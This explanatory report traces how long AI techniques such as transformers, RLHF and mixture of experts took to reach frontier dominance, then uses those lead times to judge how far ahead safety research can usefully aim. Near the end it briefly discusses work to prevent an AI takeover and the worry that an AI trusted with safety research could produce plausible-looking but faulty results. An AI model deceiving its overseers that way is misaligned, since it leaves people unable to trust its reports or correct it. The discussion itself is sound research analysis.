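A similar market suggests that traders' doubts were more about how the wager would be settled than about transformers. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* had a date one year earlier ("SOTA" means state of the art). Its rules count anything recognisable as a modified transformer and settle close calls in the transformer's favour. The price rose from 68% in December 2024 to 97% a year later.

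| Question | Earlier forecasts | Latest recorded forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The wager, on Metaculus | 72% (October 2024), 90% (2025) | 98% (November 2025) |
| The wager, on Manifold | 56% (August 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
| Transformers still lead by 2026, on Manifold | 68% (December 2024) | 97% (December 2025) |

One trader gave up a bet against transformers because they expected developers to stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO. But developers are still looking for new architectures. Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, left Google in June 2026 to lead architecture research at OpenAI. Any results of that research will probably come too late to affect the wager.

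With less than a month left, Frankle is very likely to win. No known model without attention leads on most language benchmarks, and the reported design of GPT-6 Astra, a looped transformer, would still count as transformer-like. The main uncertainty is that the companies with the strongest models don't publish their architectures, so Rush and Frankle may have to settle the bet by assuming that those architectures haven't fundamentally changed.

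### How mixed designs complicate settlement

The answer could depend heavily on what counts as "Transformer-like", as open-weight models show. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, also has 69 linear-attention layers and 24 others, which use full attention according to SGLang's *Kimi K3*. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka describes the model as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear, a much smaller model from the year before. Kimi K3 isn't the overall leader, but a leading closed model could have a similar design without outsiders knowing.

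| Possible rule | Is Kimi K3 a transformer? |
|---|---|
| Every layer uses full attention | No, because 69 of 93 don't |
| Most layers use full attention | No, because only 26% do |
| Most layers use attention of any kind, including linear | Yes, because all 93 do |
| The design is recognisable as a modified transformer | Probably |

A Manifold user who asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models reported his ruling that they count as long as the experts are transformers. The market's page has no equally clear ruling on models that mix attention and state-space layers. Rush was unsure about diffusion models, which can use transformer layers, and told Potts that he would have to discuss it with Frankle.

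### Will the first AGI be a transformer?

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who catalogued model components) asked on Metaculus, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* In October 2024 the median of 267 forecasts was 95%. The mean was 84.8%, so a minority must have given much lower numbers. For example, the mean would be 84.8% if 85% of forecasters said 95% and the rest said 27%.

Transformers get much lower odds. Manifold's market *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* was at 51% on 1 February 2026. It had fallen to 44% by 23 February, the latest price on record. A few trades may have caused the fall, so it is weak evidence that opinion had changed.

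The broader claim has to be at least as likely, because every transformer is a deep learning system. The relationship is

P(transformer) = P(deep learning) × P(transformer, given deep learning)

If the first AGI has a 95% chance of using deep learning, the two Manifold prices imply a 46% to 54% chance that it will be a transformer, given that it uses deep learning. This is only a rough estimate, because different people made the two sets of forecasts more than a year apart. Forecasters seem almost certain that the first AGI will use deep learning, but about evenly split on whether it will be a transformer. It could also be a state-space model or some unknown kind of neural network.

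The time left before AGI also matters, because a longer wait gives researchers more chances to replace the transformer. In April 2026, Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* stood at 15%, which implies a risk of about 9% a year. If that risk stayed constant, the chance that transformers were still dominant would be about 80% in 2028 and 44% in late 2034. Traders who gave 44% may therefore have expected AGI in the 2030s, or thought that AGI itself would require a new design. The 15% figure comes from only a handful of traders, so these dates are illustrative.

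Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?* gave a finer breakdown in May 2026, though again from very few traders. They put 7% on transformers being enough by themselves, 50% on transformers remaining central but needing further breakthroughs, 5% on a different kind of large foundation model, and 38% on a new paradigm, such as LeCun's proposal.

Even these categories overlap. LeCun's proposal uses neural networks, so its success would confirm the deep learning forecast. Several of the prototypes also process images with transformer layers. Under the rules of Manifold's market on the first AGI, a model counts as a transformer if it combines information across its input mainly through attention. An AGI built to LeCun's design could therefore count as a new paradigm in one market and a transformer in the other.

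Kimi K3 would be hard to classify under those rules too. They include linear attention but exclude recurrence, and a linear attention layer that keeps a running summary fits both descriptions. If public information can't settle the question, the market resolves according to how the developer advertises the model.

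## What the cases share and where they differ

The five techniques dated so far took between two months and 24 years to go from their main paper to frontier dominance. The brackets after each date in the table give the number of years from that date to dominance.

| Technique | Ancestor | Paper | Demonstration | First frontier use | Frontier dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1980 (33) | 1989 (24) | 2012 (1) | 2012 (1) | 2013 |
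| Transformer | September 2014 (5) | June 2017 (2) | June 2018 (1) | June 2018 (1) | 2019 |
| RLHF | 2012 (11) | June 2017 (6) | September 2020 (3) | January 2022 (1–2) | 2023 |
| Reasoning training | January 2022 (3.2) | January 2025 (0.2) | September 2024 (0.5) | September 2024 (0.5) | March 2025 |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 (34) | January 2017 (8.3) | January 2021 (4.3) | February 2024 (1.2) | April 2025 |

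Two of the demonstration dates are debatable. Translation specialists had seen good evidence for the transformer a year earlier, and models trained with RLHF did not handle general requests until InstructGPT.

### What holds across all five

The intervals measured from an ancestor range from three to 34 years, so some techniques were in print for decades before they mattered. No interval measured from a convincing demonstration is much longer than four years. The interval from the first known use in a frontier model varies least, and in every case most leading developers had the technique six months to two years after that use. A majority took about as long to copy a success in 2025, when the developers included some of the richest companies in the world, as in 2013, when the ImageNet teams were small groups with a few graphics cards. Nearly all the variation comes from the years before anyone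 used the technique in a leading system.

Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* plots the jump in accuracy around 2012 and says that new techniques rarely become dominant as quickly as deep learning did. The five successful techniques compared here, however, typically took about a year.

The short intervals after a demonstration partly reflect hindsight, though. We call a result a convincing demonstration because developers then adopted the technique, and an equally impressive result that didn't lead to adoption would not be in the table. By 2022, Sasha Rush was impressed enough by state-space models to bet on them against the transformer, and more than four years later there is still no evidence that most leading models use them.

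### Have lead times shortened?

The intervals from paper to dominance show little trend when the techniques are ordered by when they became dominant: 24 years, 2 years, 6 years, two months and 8 years. The most recent to become dominant was the second slowest. The intervals seem to shrink sharply when ordered by publication date, from 24 years for the 1989 paper to 8, 2 and 6 years for the three from 2017 and two months for the one from 2025.

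The first ordering is misleading because the slow recent cases haven't finished. A technique that became dominant by December 2026 can't have taken more than ten years if it was published in January 2017, or more than two if it was published in January 2025. A list of finished cases would therefore show shorter intervals for recent papers even if techniques still took as long as before to become dominant. If linear attention, published in 2020, became dominant in 2030, it would add a ten-year interval to the recent end of the list.

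A fairer test would compare the share of all proposed techniques that became dominant within a fixed time, such as three years from publication, in different periods. Two of the five techniques did so, the transformer and reasoning training, and both papers are from 2017 or later. But nobody has counted all the proposals from each period, so we can't tell whether a higher success rate or a larger number of attempts explains this.

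Methods may now spread faster among researchers. *AI Marker-based Large-scale AI Literature Mining* (2020) measured how widely researchers had applied new methods to different datasets within two years of publication, and found that the rate rose over time. The increase may only reflect growth in the number of researchers and datasets, and the paper doesn't measure use in frontier models.

If lead times really have shortened, there are three possible reasons, though none fits every case. More companies now have the money and staff to test each idea, but mixture of experts took eight years over exactly the period in which funding grew most. Developers also already own large computers, which fits reasoning training, but they owned them for much of the time before they adopted mixture of experts. Finally, recent changes may have been easier to make, because a company can apply a new post-training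 method to an existing model. However, RLHF is also a post-training method, and it took three times as long as the transformer, which required training from scratch.

The cases fit better with the explanation that the interval depends on how much else was missing when the paper came out. Convolutional networks lacked enough data and computing power in 1989, and RLHF lacked a capable language model in 2017, but reasoning training had almost everything it needed by 2024. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly attributes the faster rise in capabilities since April 2024 to investment in reinforcement learning, better post-training and more mature infrastructure, and treats reasoning models as only the most visible result. If this explanation is right, a new paper that depends on something that doesn't exist yet could still take decades to matter.

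### Forecasting the next change from the age of the present one

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander used another forecasting method in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. For the sake of argument, he accepts some critics' claims that language models can't become AGI and that AGI needs a new paradigm (a new general approach to building AI). He disputes their conclusion that AGI must therefore be far away.

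Alexander estimated the wait for the next big advance using Lindy's Law, the idea that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. The transformer was nine years old at the time, and deep learning, which he dates from 2010, was sixteen. This gives a median wait of nine years for an advance as big as the transformer and sixteen for one as big as deep learning, with a 25% chance of waiting less than about three years for the first and about five for the second. Many people who expect language models to be enough for AGI think it will arrive in roughly that time.

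*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that this rule can arise solely because we don't know the rate at which successors appear. Suppose that rate is a constant k per year, so the chance that none appears in the next t years is e^(−kt). If we knew k, the age of the present approach would be irrelevant to how much longer it will last, just as a radioactive atom that has lasted a century is no more or less likely to decay tomorrow than a new one.

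But we don't know k, so suppose that every value is equally likely at the start. Each year without a successor is evidence against the high values, because at a high rate one would probably have appeared already. After a years, the weight on each value of k is proportional to e^(−ka). Averaging over all values from zero to infinity, the chance of waiting more than another t years is

P(wait > t) = ∫e^(−k(a+t)) dk / ∫e^(−ka) dk = (1/(a + t)) / (1/a) = a/(a + t)

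The chance of a longer wait is 1/2 at the median, so t = a. It is 3/4 at the 25th percentile, so t = a/3, and 1/4 at the 75th, so t = 3a, or 27 years for a successor to the transformer. The upper tail is so long that the average wait is infinite, which means the rule works only for medians and other percentiles. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, from the same month, Alexander calculates a 22% chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years, which matches 2/(7 + 2).

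### When age is a poor guide

The rule is also called Gott's rule, after the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who defended it by arguing that we probably aren't observing anything at a special moment in its life. Alexander similarly argues that if a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, it would be a remarkable coincidence to walk past in the hour before its next eruption.

The physicist Carlton Caves disputes this argument in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). He agrees that half of all the things now in progress are in the first half of their lives, but argues that this doesn't give something of known age an even chance of lasting as long again. Once we know the age, he says, we should rule out any lifespan shorter than that and rescale our prior probabilities for the rest. This gives Gott's rule only if the prior probability of a total lifespan T is proportional to 1/T²,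 which means that no length of time is typical.

Dogs do have a typical lifespan, so Caves offered Gott a bet on them in 1999. He picked the six dogs over ten years old from a list of 24 pet dogs, and offered to bet $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, but Caves would have won all six bets.

The best reason to use the rule here is that we know little about how long AI paradigms last, though we do know something. The LSTM dates from 1997 and the transformer from 2017. A forecaster who applied the rule to the LSTM every year would have predicted its successor too early until 2007 and too late after that. Ord shows that over the whole lifetime of anything, even a person, half of these forecasts are too low and half are too high, but they can still be very inaccurate. In June 2016, a year before the transformer appeared, the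 rule gave the 19-year-old LSTM only a 5% chance of having a successor within a year.

Alexander considers more than age. He thinks that growth in the number of researchers usually offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. He expects the number of AI researchers to grow faster than needed to offset this difficulty, especially once AI systems do some of the research, so he calls Lindy's Law a useful upper bound. If advances did come at a constant rate, we could estimate that rate from past gaps without using age. But the gaps in Alexander's list of landmarks keep shrinking: 43 years from the multi-layer perceptron (an early layered network) to modern deep learning, then 7 to the transformer, 5 to RLHF and chatbots, and 2 to reasoning models. Advances may have sped up, or people may list recent ones in more detail.

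### What counts as a comparable advance

The answer depends mostly on which past advance the next one has to match.

| Starting point | Year | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of a successor within | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer, from dominance | 2019 | 7 years | 2.3 years | 7 years |
| Transformer, from the paper | 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
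| Attention in translation | 2014 | 12 years | 4 years | 12 years |
| Deep learning, by Alexander's date | 2010 | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years |
| Convolutional networks with backpropagation | 1989 | 37 years | 12 years | 37 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |

People use "paradigm" for changes of very different sizes. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) counts at least four paradigm changes between October 2018 and July 2026, or about one every two years, and none replaced the transformer. *LLMs4All* (2025) says a new paradigm began with the first GPT, which had the same basic architecture as BERT but a different training task. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, by contrast, describes ChatGPT as mainly a new way of offering a model to the public.

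Efficiency is a more exact way to compare advances. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2017 training budgets, the transformer needed about 77 times less computation than an LSTM to reach the same performance. They cite earlier estimates of 20 to 60 times. No later refinement produced a gain nearly as large, which supports Alexander's decision to date the present paradigm from the transformer. It also means there has been only one such advance since 2012, which is too few to estimate a rate.

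The wait also has to start and end with the same kind of event. If it starts with the publication of the transformer paper, the rule forecasts the publication of a successor, and we can't tell whether that has already happened. Convolutional networks trained with backpropagation were in print for 23 years before most vision specialists took them seriously. Linear attention or some obscure paper from 2024 could be in the same position now, in which case the wait is already over.

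Measuring from when one technique becomes dominant to when the next one does avoids this problem. In April 2026 the transformer had been dominant for a little under seven years, and the rule gave about a 20% chance that it would lose that position before 2028. The few traders on Manifold gave a similar estimate, 15%.

Alexander argues that an advance as big as the transformer could come soon. Even if he is right, that advance might not supply the important thing that critics say is missing for AGI.

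### Would developers scale a new approach quickly?

Alexander expects little delay between the invention of a new paradigm and its full use. He argues that scaling up took most of the five years between the transformer paper and ChatGPT, and that the computers needed for it now exist. If someone invented a new paradigm in 2030, any leading developer willing to take the risk could quickly use it to train a very large model. He thinks developers won't take that risk while language models keep improving with scale. If that improvement stopped, he expects they would spend a few confused months trying out proposals they already had before progress resumed.

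Reasoning training is the best precedent for the rapid adoption of a new paradigm. Developers already had the computers and models they needed, and most adopted it within six months of seeing it work. However, it was a much smaller change than a new paradigm, and it improved existing models instead of replacing them.

Mixture of experts is a precedent for slow adoption. Most developers took more than four years to switch to it after Google's demonstration, and Meta, which had ample computing power, kept the older design in 2024 because it seemed more stable to train. A new paradigm would probably raise more engineering problems than mixture of experts did, and it would have to compete for chips that are already earning money. Developers seem more willing to look for alternatives than Alexander suggests, since OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer to lead architecture research while language models were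 still improving.

### Would there be any warning?

Steven Byrnes, who doubts that changes to the core algorithm explain much of language models' progress, expects the next paradigm to be far more abrupt. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a mostly uniform learning algorithm that people have used for everything from farming to rocket design. He thinks researchers will probably discover something similar in 5 to 25 years, a range that includes both of Alexander's medians.

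Byrnes then expects that getting from a system that seems irrelevant to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. That would take two years at most, and perhaps only a single training run. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system. If so, tens of thousands of groups could build such a system, and the large computers in Alexander's argument would hardly matter.

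Byrnes expects this abruptness because of how he thinks such a system would learn. A language model becomes useful early because it imitates human text. Byrnes compares the next paradigm to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which started from scratch and improved by playing against itself. Such a system has to work out most things for itself before it is useful at all, and he thinks that whatever gets it that far would soon take it past human level.

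Paul Christiano has long argued for a smoother path, and the most detailed reply along those lines is a comment under Byrnes's post. The commenter argues that someone will have a worse version of a new approach before anyone has the complete one. Developers would probably combine the worse version with language models, and would first get strong results on very large clusters. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a much bigger machine to automate large parts of AI research. The commenter adds that the core of a language model would also fit in a 30-page guide, yet getting from there to current systems took years of work.

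Byrnes answers that a gradual path requires a bottleneck that lets a system do impressive work but keeps it short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one. The commenter suggests efficiency could be that bottleneck, because early versions might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take time.

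Of these cases, AlexNet best supports Byrnes. Three people at a university used two gaming cards and a technique most specialists had dismissed, and within about a year most entrants in the field's leading contest had switched to it. But the first version was far from complete. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* defines a large discontinuity as more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and AlexNet fell short of that. The winning error rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points the year before and fell by 9.4 with AlexNet, or about four years' progress in one. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, AlexNet was the first entry to beat a human beginner, while a well-practised person got 5.1% wrong. Networks took about three more years to match the well-practised person.

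Go is the closest precedent for a system that learns without imitation, and both sides can cite it. The commenter notes that in one training run, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to better than the best in about 25 hours. But Go programs took many years to cross the range of human skill, and relied for much of that time on human games and rules of thumb.

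The other techniques mostly support Christiano's side. Researchers added attention to recurrent networks for almost three years before the transformer removed the recurrent part, which is the kind of mixing the commenter expects. Mixture of experts also started out inside a recurrent network. Researchers used RLHF to train a simulated robot to do backflips, and then to train language models to write summaries, before OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. The transformer was a sudden invention, but much of its advantage appeared only as training budgets grew over several years.

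All five cases were neural networks trained with backpropagation, so none directly tests a completely different learning algorithm. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake, but he points to exceptions such as wheels on suitcases, which could have appeared many years earlier. He also expects language models to matter no more than ordinary research software in finding the next paradigm. If they do much of the searching, the developers with the best models are more likely to find it first than an unknown group with a gaming graphics card.

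Christiano's side is right about warning only if weaker versions appear and people take them seriously. Weaker versions appeared in all five cases. In 1989, a convolutional network read digits about as well as any other system, but most vision researchers ignored the approach until 2012. Some people took longer. One reader of Astral Codex Ten recalled dropping out of an AI doctorate in 2016, four years after AlexNet, and thinking that deep learning was a fad.

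## How far ahead safety research can usefully aim

In 2014 and 2015, before the transformer was published, Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt each asked when to do different kinds of work on the risks of AI. Ord favoured leaving specific research until later, while Cotton-Barratt favoured doing more of it early. Neither had figures for how long AI designs last. Lead times can supply some, although much still depends on judgement.

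### Ord's reasons for waiting

Ord's 2014 post for the Global Priorities Project imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. It might later turn out that AI was not the main danger, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. By waiting until the problem was clearer, she could have avoided wasting the effort. Other things being equal, an hour of work is therefore worth more the later it comes. Ord gave four reasons why other things are not equal:

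- *Course setting.* If a movement is heading the wrong way, correcting it early saves more effort than correcting it late.
- *Self-improvement.* People who take a degree early in their careers have longer to use it.
- *Growth.* Ord thought that an hour of recruiting could produce a hundred extra hours of work later.
- *Serial depth.* Some research has to happen in stages, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this one.

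He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He was assuming that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away, based on the Müller-Bostrom survey's median dates of 2040 for all respondents and 2050 for the most cited authors. He made exceptions for early research that could show whether a risk was credible, attract academics to the subject or keep a young movement going, and he would justify such research by these side effects.

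Twelve years later, a curator on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with limited resources, shared the post again and asked whether the movement should have spent the decade building up more money, influence, general expertise and members. One commenter acknowledged a marked success but thought the movement still had too little talent and power for the biggest problems, and had several times drained resources from activities that helped it grow. Another wanted it to invest in growth the way the School for Moral Ambition does. A third thought that people who expect AI soon had more influence on the discussion than their view deserved. These replies lean towards Ord, but none of the commenters assessed what the decade's specific research had achieved, which is needed to check his "tenth".

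### Cotton-Barratt's reasons for starting early

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) points out that nobody knows when safety research has to be finished. Only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives early, while many people will have the chance to prepare for AI that arrives late.

He compared two scenarios: human-level AI "soon", within 20 years, and "later", in the five decades after that. When people have little idea how hard a problem is, he argued, their chance of solving it grows roughly with the logarithm of the total work done. One more year of work is then worth ten times as much on a problem that will receive 10 researcher-years as on one that will receive 100. This gives

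v(soon) / v(later) = [p(soon) / p(later)] × [n(soon) / n(later)] × [r(later) / r(soon)]

where v is the value of a little extra work now, p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be (Ord's nearsightedness), and r is the total work the problem will receive before anyone needs the solution.

The median guesses from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three factors, which multiply to 3.3. By this estimate, work aimed at the early scenario was about three times as valuable as work aimed at the later one, even though the early scenario was less than a quarter as likely. In a second model, work done today is assumed to attract a proportional amount of further work. This model replaced the last two factors with the ratio of work already done on each problem. The median guess for that ratio was 3, which lowered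 the result to 0.66, slightly in favour of the later scenario.

The guesses varied too widely to support a firm conclusion. Combining the lowest guess for each factor in the first model gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that the two kinds of work had broadly similar value and that the early scenario might be getting too little attention.

His main point has aged well. "Soon" meant by 2035, and a ratio of 0.22 gives that scenario about 18% of the two scenarios' combined probability. Several forecasters now expect human-level AI well before 2035. If they are right, the neglected scenario will be the one that happens, but the estimate may still have been reasonable, since events with an 18% chance do happen.

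*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. Leaving aside how likely each date is, it concludes that work to prevent an AI takeover probably achieves the most if automation is 2 to 10 years away. It suggests that researchers who can start at once should lean towards the short end of that range and funders towards the long end, because new projects need time before they can use more money. It also estimates that a future without a takeover would be worth 30–50% more if automation came in 2035 than in 2027. Work aimed at 2027 would then have to reduce takeover risk by up to 1.5 times as many percentage points as work aimed at 2035 to do as much good.

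Cotton-Barratt suggested that people preparing for AI to arrive early might have to assume a particular kind of AI, so that they solve at least some cases in time. How well that works depends on n, which lead times can help to estimate.

### From lead times to a horizon

Suppose that the AI that ends up mattering arrives in h years, and that it depends on a technique that is becoming dominant at that time. The technique's paper came out L years before the arrival, where L is its lead time from the paper date. It is already in print only if L is greater than h. The chance that a researcher could find it and start work on it today is therefore

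P(L > h) × q

where q is the chance of picking the technique out from its rivals, given that it is in print.

We can use the lead times of winning techniques for the first factor. Selecting on success isn't a problem here because the formula only concerns a technique that will win. The many proposals that never win affect only q, by making the winner hard to find.

Of the five techniques dated earlier in this report, three (60%) took more than 2 years to go from paper to dominance, if the transformer took exactly two. The same three took more than 5 years, and one (20%) took more than 15. Of the components in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a little over half had been published more than 2 years before those models used them, a little under a quarter more than 5 years before, and none more than 15. The example below uses 60% for more than 2 years, 40% for more than 5 and 10% for more than 15.

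There is even less evidence for estimating q. Two years before they became dominant, three of the five techniques had been published, and two of those, RLHF and mixture of experts, had been convincingly demonstrated. Some rivals with equally impressive results never became dominant, so 50% seems reasonable for h = 2. None of the five had been convincingly demonstrated five years before it became dominant, so a researcher looking that far ahead would have to rely on small experiments and judgment. The example uses 15% for h = 5 and 5% for h = 15, the latter being the chance of picking the right technique at random from twenty candidates.

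| Years until arrival (h) | Technique already in print | Picked out, if in print (q) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 5 | 40% | 15% | 6% |
| 15 | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |

The inputs are illustrative, but the steep fall doesn't depend on their exact values. A longer wait lowers both the chance that the technique already exists and the chance that anyone can recognise it, and the two chances multiply. The results would be slightly lower if the AI that matters were the first to use the technique, because first frontier use comes six months to two years before dominance.

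### The chance that today's design lasts

A researcher can study the design that is already dominant and hope it lasts, rather than look for a new one that might replace it. If the transformer has a constant 9% risk of losing its dominance each year, as Manifold's few traders imply, the chance that it is still dominant after h years is 0.91ʰ. The age-based rule, counting from 2019, gives similar answers.

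| Years until arrival (h) | Transformer still dominant, at 9% a year | Same, by the age-based rule | A new technique in print and picked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 78% | 30% |
| 5 | 62% | 58% | 6% |
| 15 | 24% | 32% | 0.5% |

The columns differ so much because they cover different parts of the same future system. An AI built in five years could be a transformer and still depend on a training method that nobody has published yet. Similarly, someone who studied attention in 2019 was studying the architecture that frontier models still used in 2024, but could not have read about the way OpenAI would train o1. So even if the architecture will probably last, research on it may not cover whatever makes a later system dangerous.

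Work with a 62% chance of applying is worth starting now only if the early start makes it at least 1.6 times as valuable as the same work done once the design is known. For a technique with a 6% chance, the early start has to make the work about 17 times as valuable, and few projects gain that much.

The foresight horizon here is the time until research has only a 50% chance of still being relevant. It is about seven years for work on transformers, assuming a 9% annual risk that they are replaced, and less than two years for work on a technique that is not yet dominant. If the annual risk is 18%, the horizon for transformer work falls to about three and a half years. The horizon is about as short for a tool that depends on two features lasting, such as attention and reasoning written out in words, if each has an independent 9% annual risk of being replaced. Such a tool has a 39% chance of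 still applying after five years.

Ord's "less than a tenth" fits these figures for the wait he had in mind. If a design has a 9% chance of being replaced each year, it has about a 9% chance of lasting 25 years and a 4% chance of lasting 35, even before allowing for his other worries, such as working on the wrong risk altogether. His discount would be far too steep for a wait of five years, at least for work on the dominant architecture.

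### What became of early safety proposals

RLHF shows that safety research can come early and still be used, since most leading developers adopted it about six years after the 2017 paper. It probably lasted because it requires little of a system beyond outputs that people can compare. It worked on simulated robots, Atari players and transformers.

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network is calculating, was more closely tied to a particular network design. *Zoom In*, published in March 2020 by Chris Olah and others, introduced a series of articles on reverse-engineering neural networks. Its main subject was InceptionV1, the 2014 image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Olah and colleagues claimed that networks contain meaningful features, that these features connect into circuits people can understand, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

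Twenty-one months later, an Anthropic team that included Olah tried to do the same for language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) wrote that the circuits approach "needs to be significantly rethought". Convolutional networks have nothing like attention heads, the separate attention calculations that run side by side in a transformer layer. Each transformer layer also adds its results to a running total, called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. The stream's coordinates can be rotated, along with the weights that use them, without changing what the model does, so a single coordinate need not mean anything. This rules out some of the methods that had worked on image networks.

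The team went back to very small models, with at most two layers and nothing in them but attention. (GPT-3 has 96 layers.) In the two-layer models they found pairs of heads that work together to repeat patterns:

1. A head in the first layer adds to each token some information about the token before it.
2. A head in the second layer, called an induction head, uses this to find places where the current token appeared earlier, and looks at what came next.
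3. It then makes that next token more likely. If a story has mentioned "Ludmila Petrova", a second "Ludmila" raises the chance of "Petrova".

The heads worked even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word patterns could not have helped. The team also found similar heads in large models, but had much less success with the feedforward layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

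The image-network methods lost much of their relevance to frontier AI because of the transformer, which was already well known. When *Zoom In* came out, the transformer had been published for nearly three years and had dominated language modelling for about one. The difficulty was in choosing it from the techniques already published. Olah's team may have had good reasons to study convolutional networks, which still led in vision. Their general claims lasted better than their methods, since Elhage and colleagues were still looking for circuits and still finding the same ones in different models.

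Designs have since changed again, but the classic interpretability methods still focus almost entirely on transformers, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field. A mixture of experts makes circuits harder to find because information can take so many routes. A typical layer of DeepSeek-V3 has about 410 trillion ways to choose a token's 8 experts from the 256. Designs like Mamba also raise questions that earlier work didn't address, such as how their running summary stores information and how to trace a cause through its updates.

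The switch to mixtures of experts may also make models easier to understand, since it replaces the feedforward layers that Elhage's team could make little sense of. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that individual experts specialise in narrow tasks, which gives researchers a natural unit to study. It also cites experiments on toy models in which superposition decreased as the router became more selective. Superposition is the storage of several concepts in overlapping sets of units, which makes networks hard to read.

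The 2018 research agenda based on learned rewards is a third case. Developers adopted its central idea, but DeepSeek has since dropped the separate reward model. As with circuits, the broad idea lasted longer than the method. These are only three proposals, all prominent enough to be remembered, so we can't use them to estimate what share of early safety work becomes useful.

### Work meant to outlast a change of design

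The safety researcher John Wentworth drew a general lesson from Olah's move to transformers. In his essay *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm*, online by February 2022, he advises researchers to look for results simple and general enough to survive a change of paradigm. His example is Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem, which links each symmetry of the laws of physics to a conserved quantity, such as energy. Noether's proof applied only to classical physics. Quantum mechanics replaced it within a few decades, but the principle survived and helped physicists find the new laws.

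Wentworth applies this to his own work on abstraction, which studies how a short summary can stand in for a lot of detail. He expects his exact definition of redundant information to become obsolete, but thinks the broader idea that abstractions summarise information found in many places at once will probably survive. Wentworth's minimum test for people in Olah's position was whether a principle or tool worked on both convolutional networks and transformers. He advised against trying to jump straight to the next paradigm, because there are too many possible replacements and researchers need established principles to narrow the search.

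He also predicted that the next paradigm was less than five years away. That period ends in early 2027, and the transformer is still dominant. He allowed for "major qualitative shifts" among transformer-based models, and reasoning training would count as one. His claim that Olah's team had restarted from "roughly square zero" was too strong, since the idea of circuits carried over. But that supports his advice, because the part that carried over was the most general.

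General safety research becomes more valuable relative to work on a specific design the longer it takes for the critical AI to arrive. Suppose a general principle has a 90% chance of still applying when that AI arrives. Given the 9% annual risk that transformers are replaced, research on the principle beats work on transformers at h = 2 only if it is at least 92% as useful as the transformer work would be if transformers lasted. That threshold falls to 69% at h = 5 and 27% at h = 15.

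General work can also take a long time to pay off. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, a post from January 2024, reports a conversation about Wentworth's "natural abstraction" research. He did not think it was a good paradigm for AI alignment yet, but expected it to lead to a better one, and guessed that the field was "maybe 3" paradigms away from the right one. At five years each, that would take 15 years. Work that doesn't depend on any particular network may also go unused. Yudkowsky's institute worked on mathematical theories of ideal agents, which no change of architecture could have made obsolete, but developers don't train frontier models with them.

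There is also a good case for studying current systems, even if designs will change. Experiments on a real model can show within weeks that an idea is wrong, while a theory about unknown systems can be wrong for years before anyone notices. Engineers also tend to replace one part of a system at a time, so some safety work carries over to new designs. A test that checks only a model's answers still works after the attention mechanism changes, and a better method for filtering training data may work with almost any network.

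Current safety methods may also only need to last until AI systems can take over safety research. People who favour research on lasting principles object that this hand-over is the dangerous step. An AI could produce safety research that looks good but fails on the next design, and people who had studied only the current design might not notice.

If that is right, researchers need some general understanding before the hand-over, however soon it comes. But they also need to be able to tell whether the AI doing the work is trustworthy, and that AI will probably be built much like today's models.

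### Short timelines and automated research

Some forecasters think the hand-over is about a year away. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

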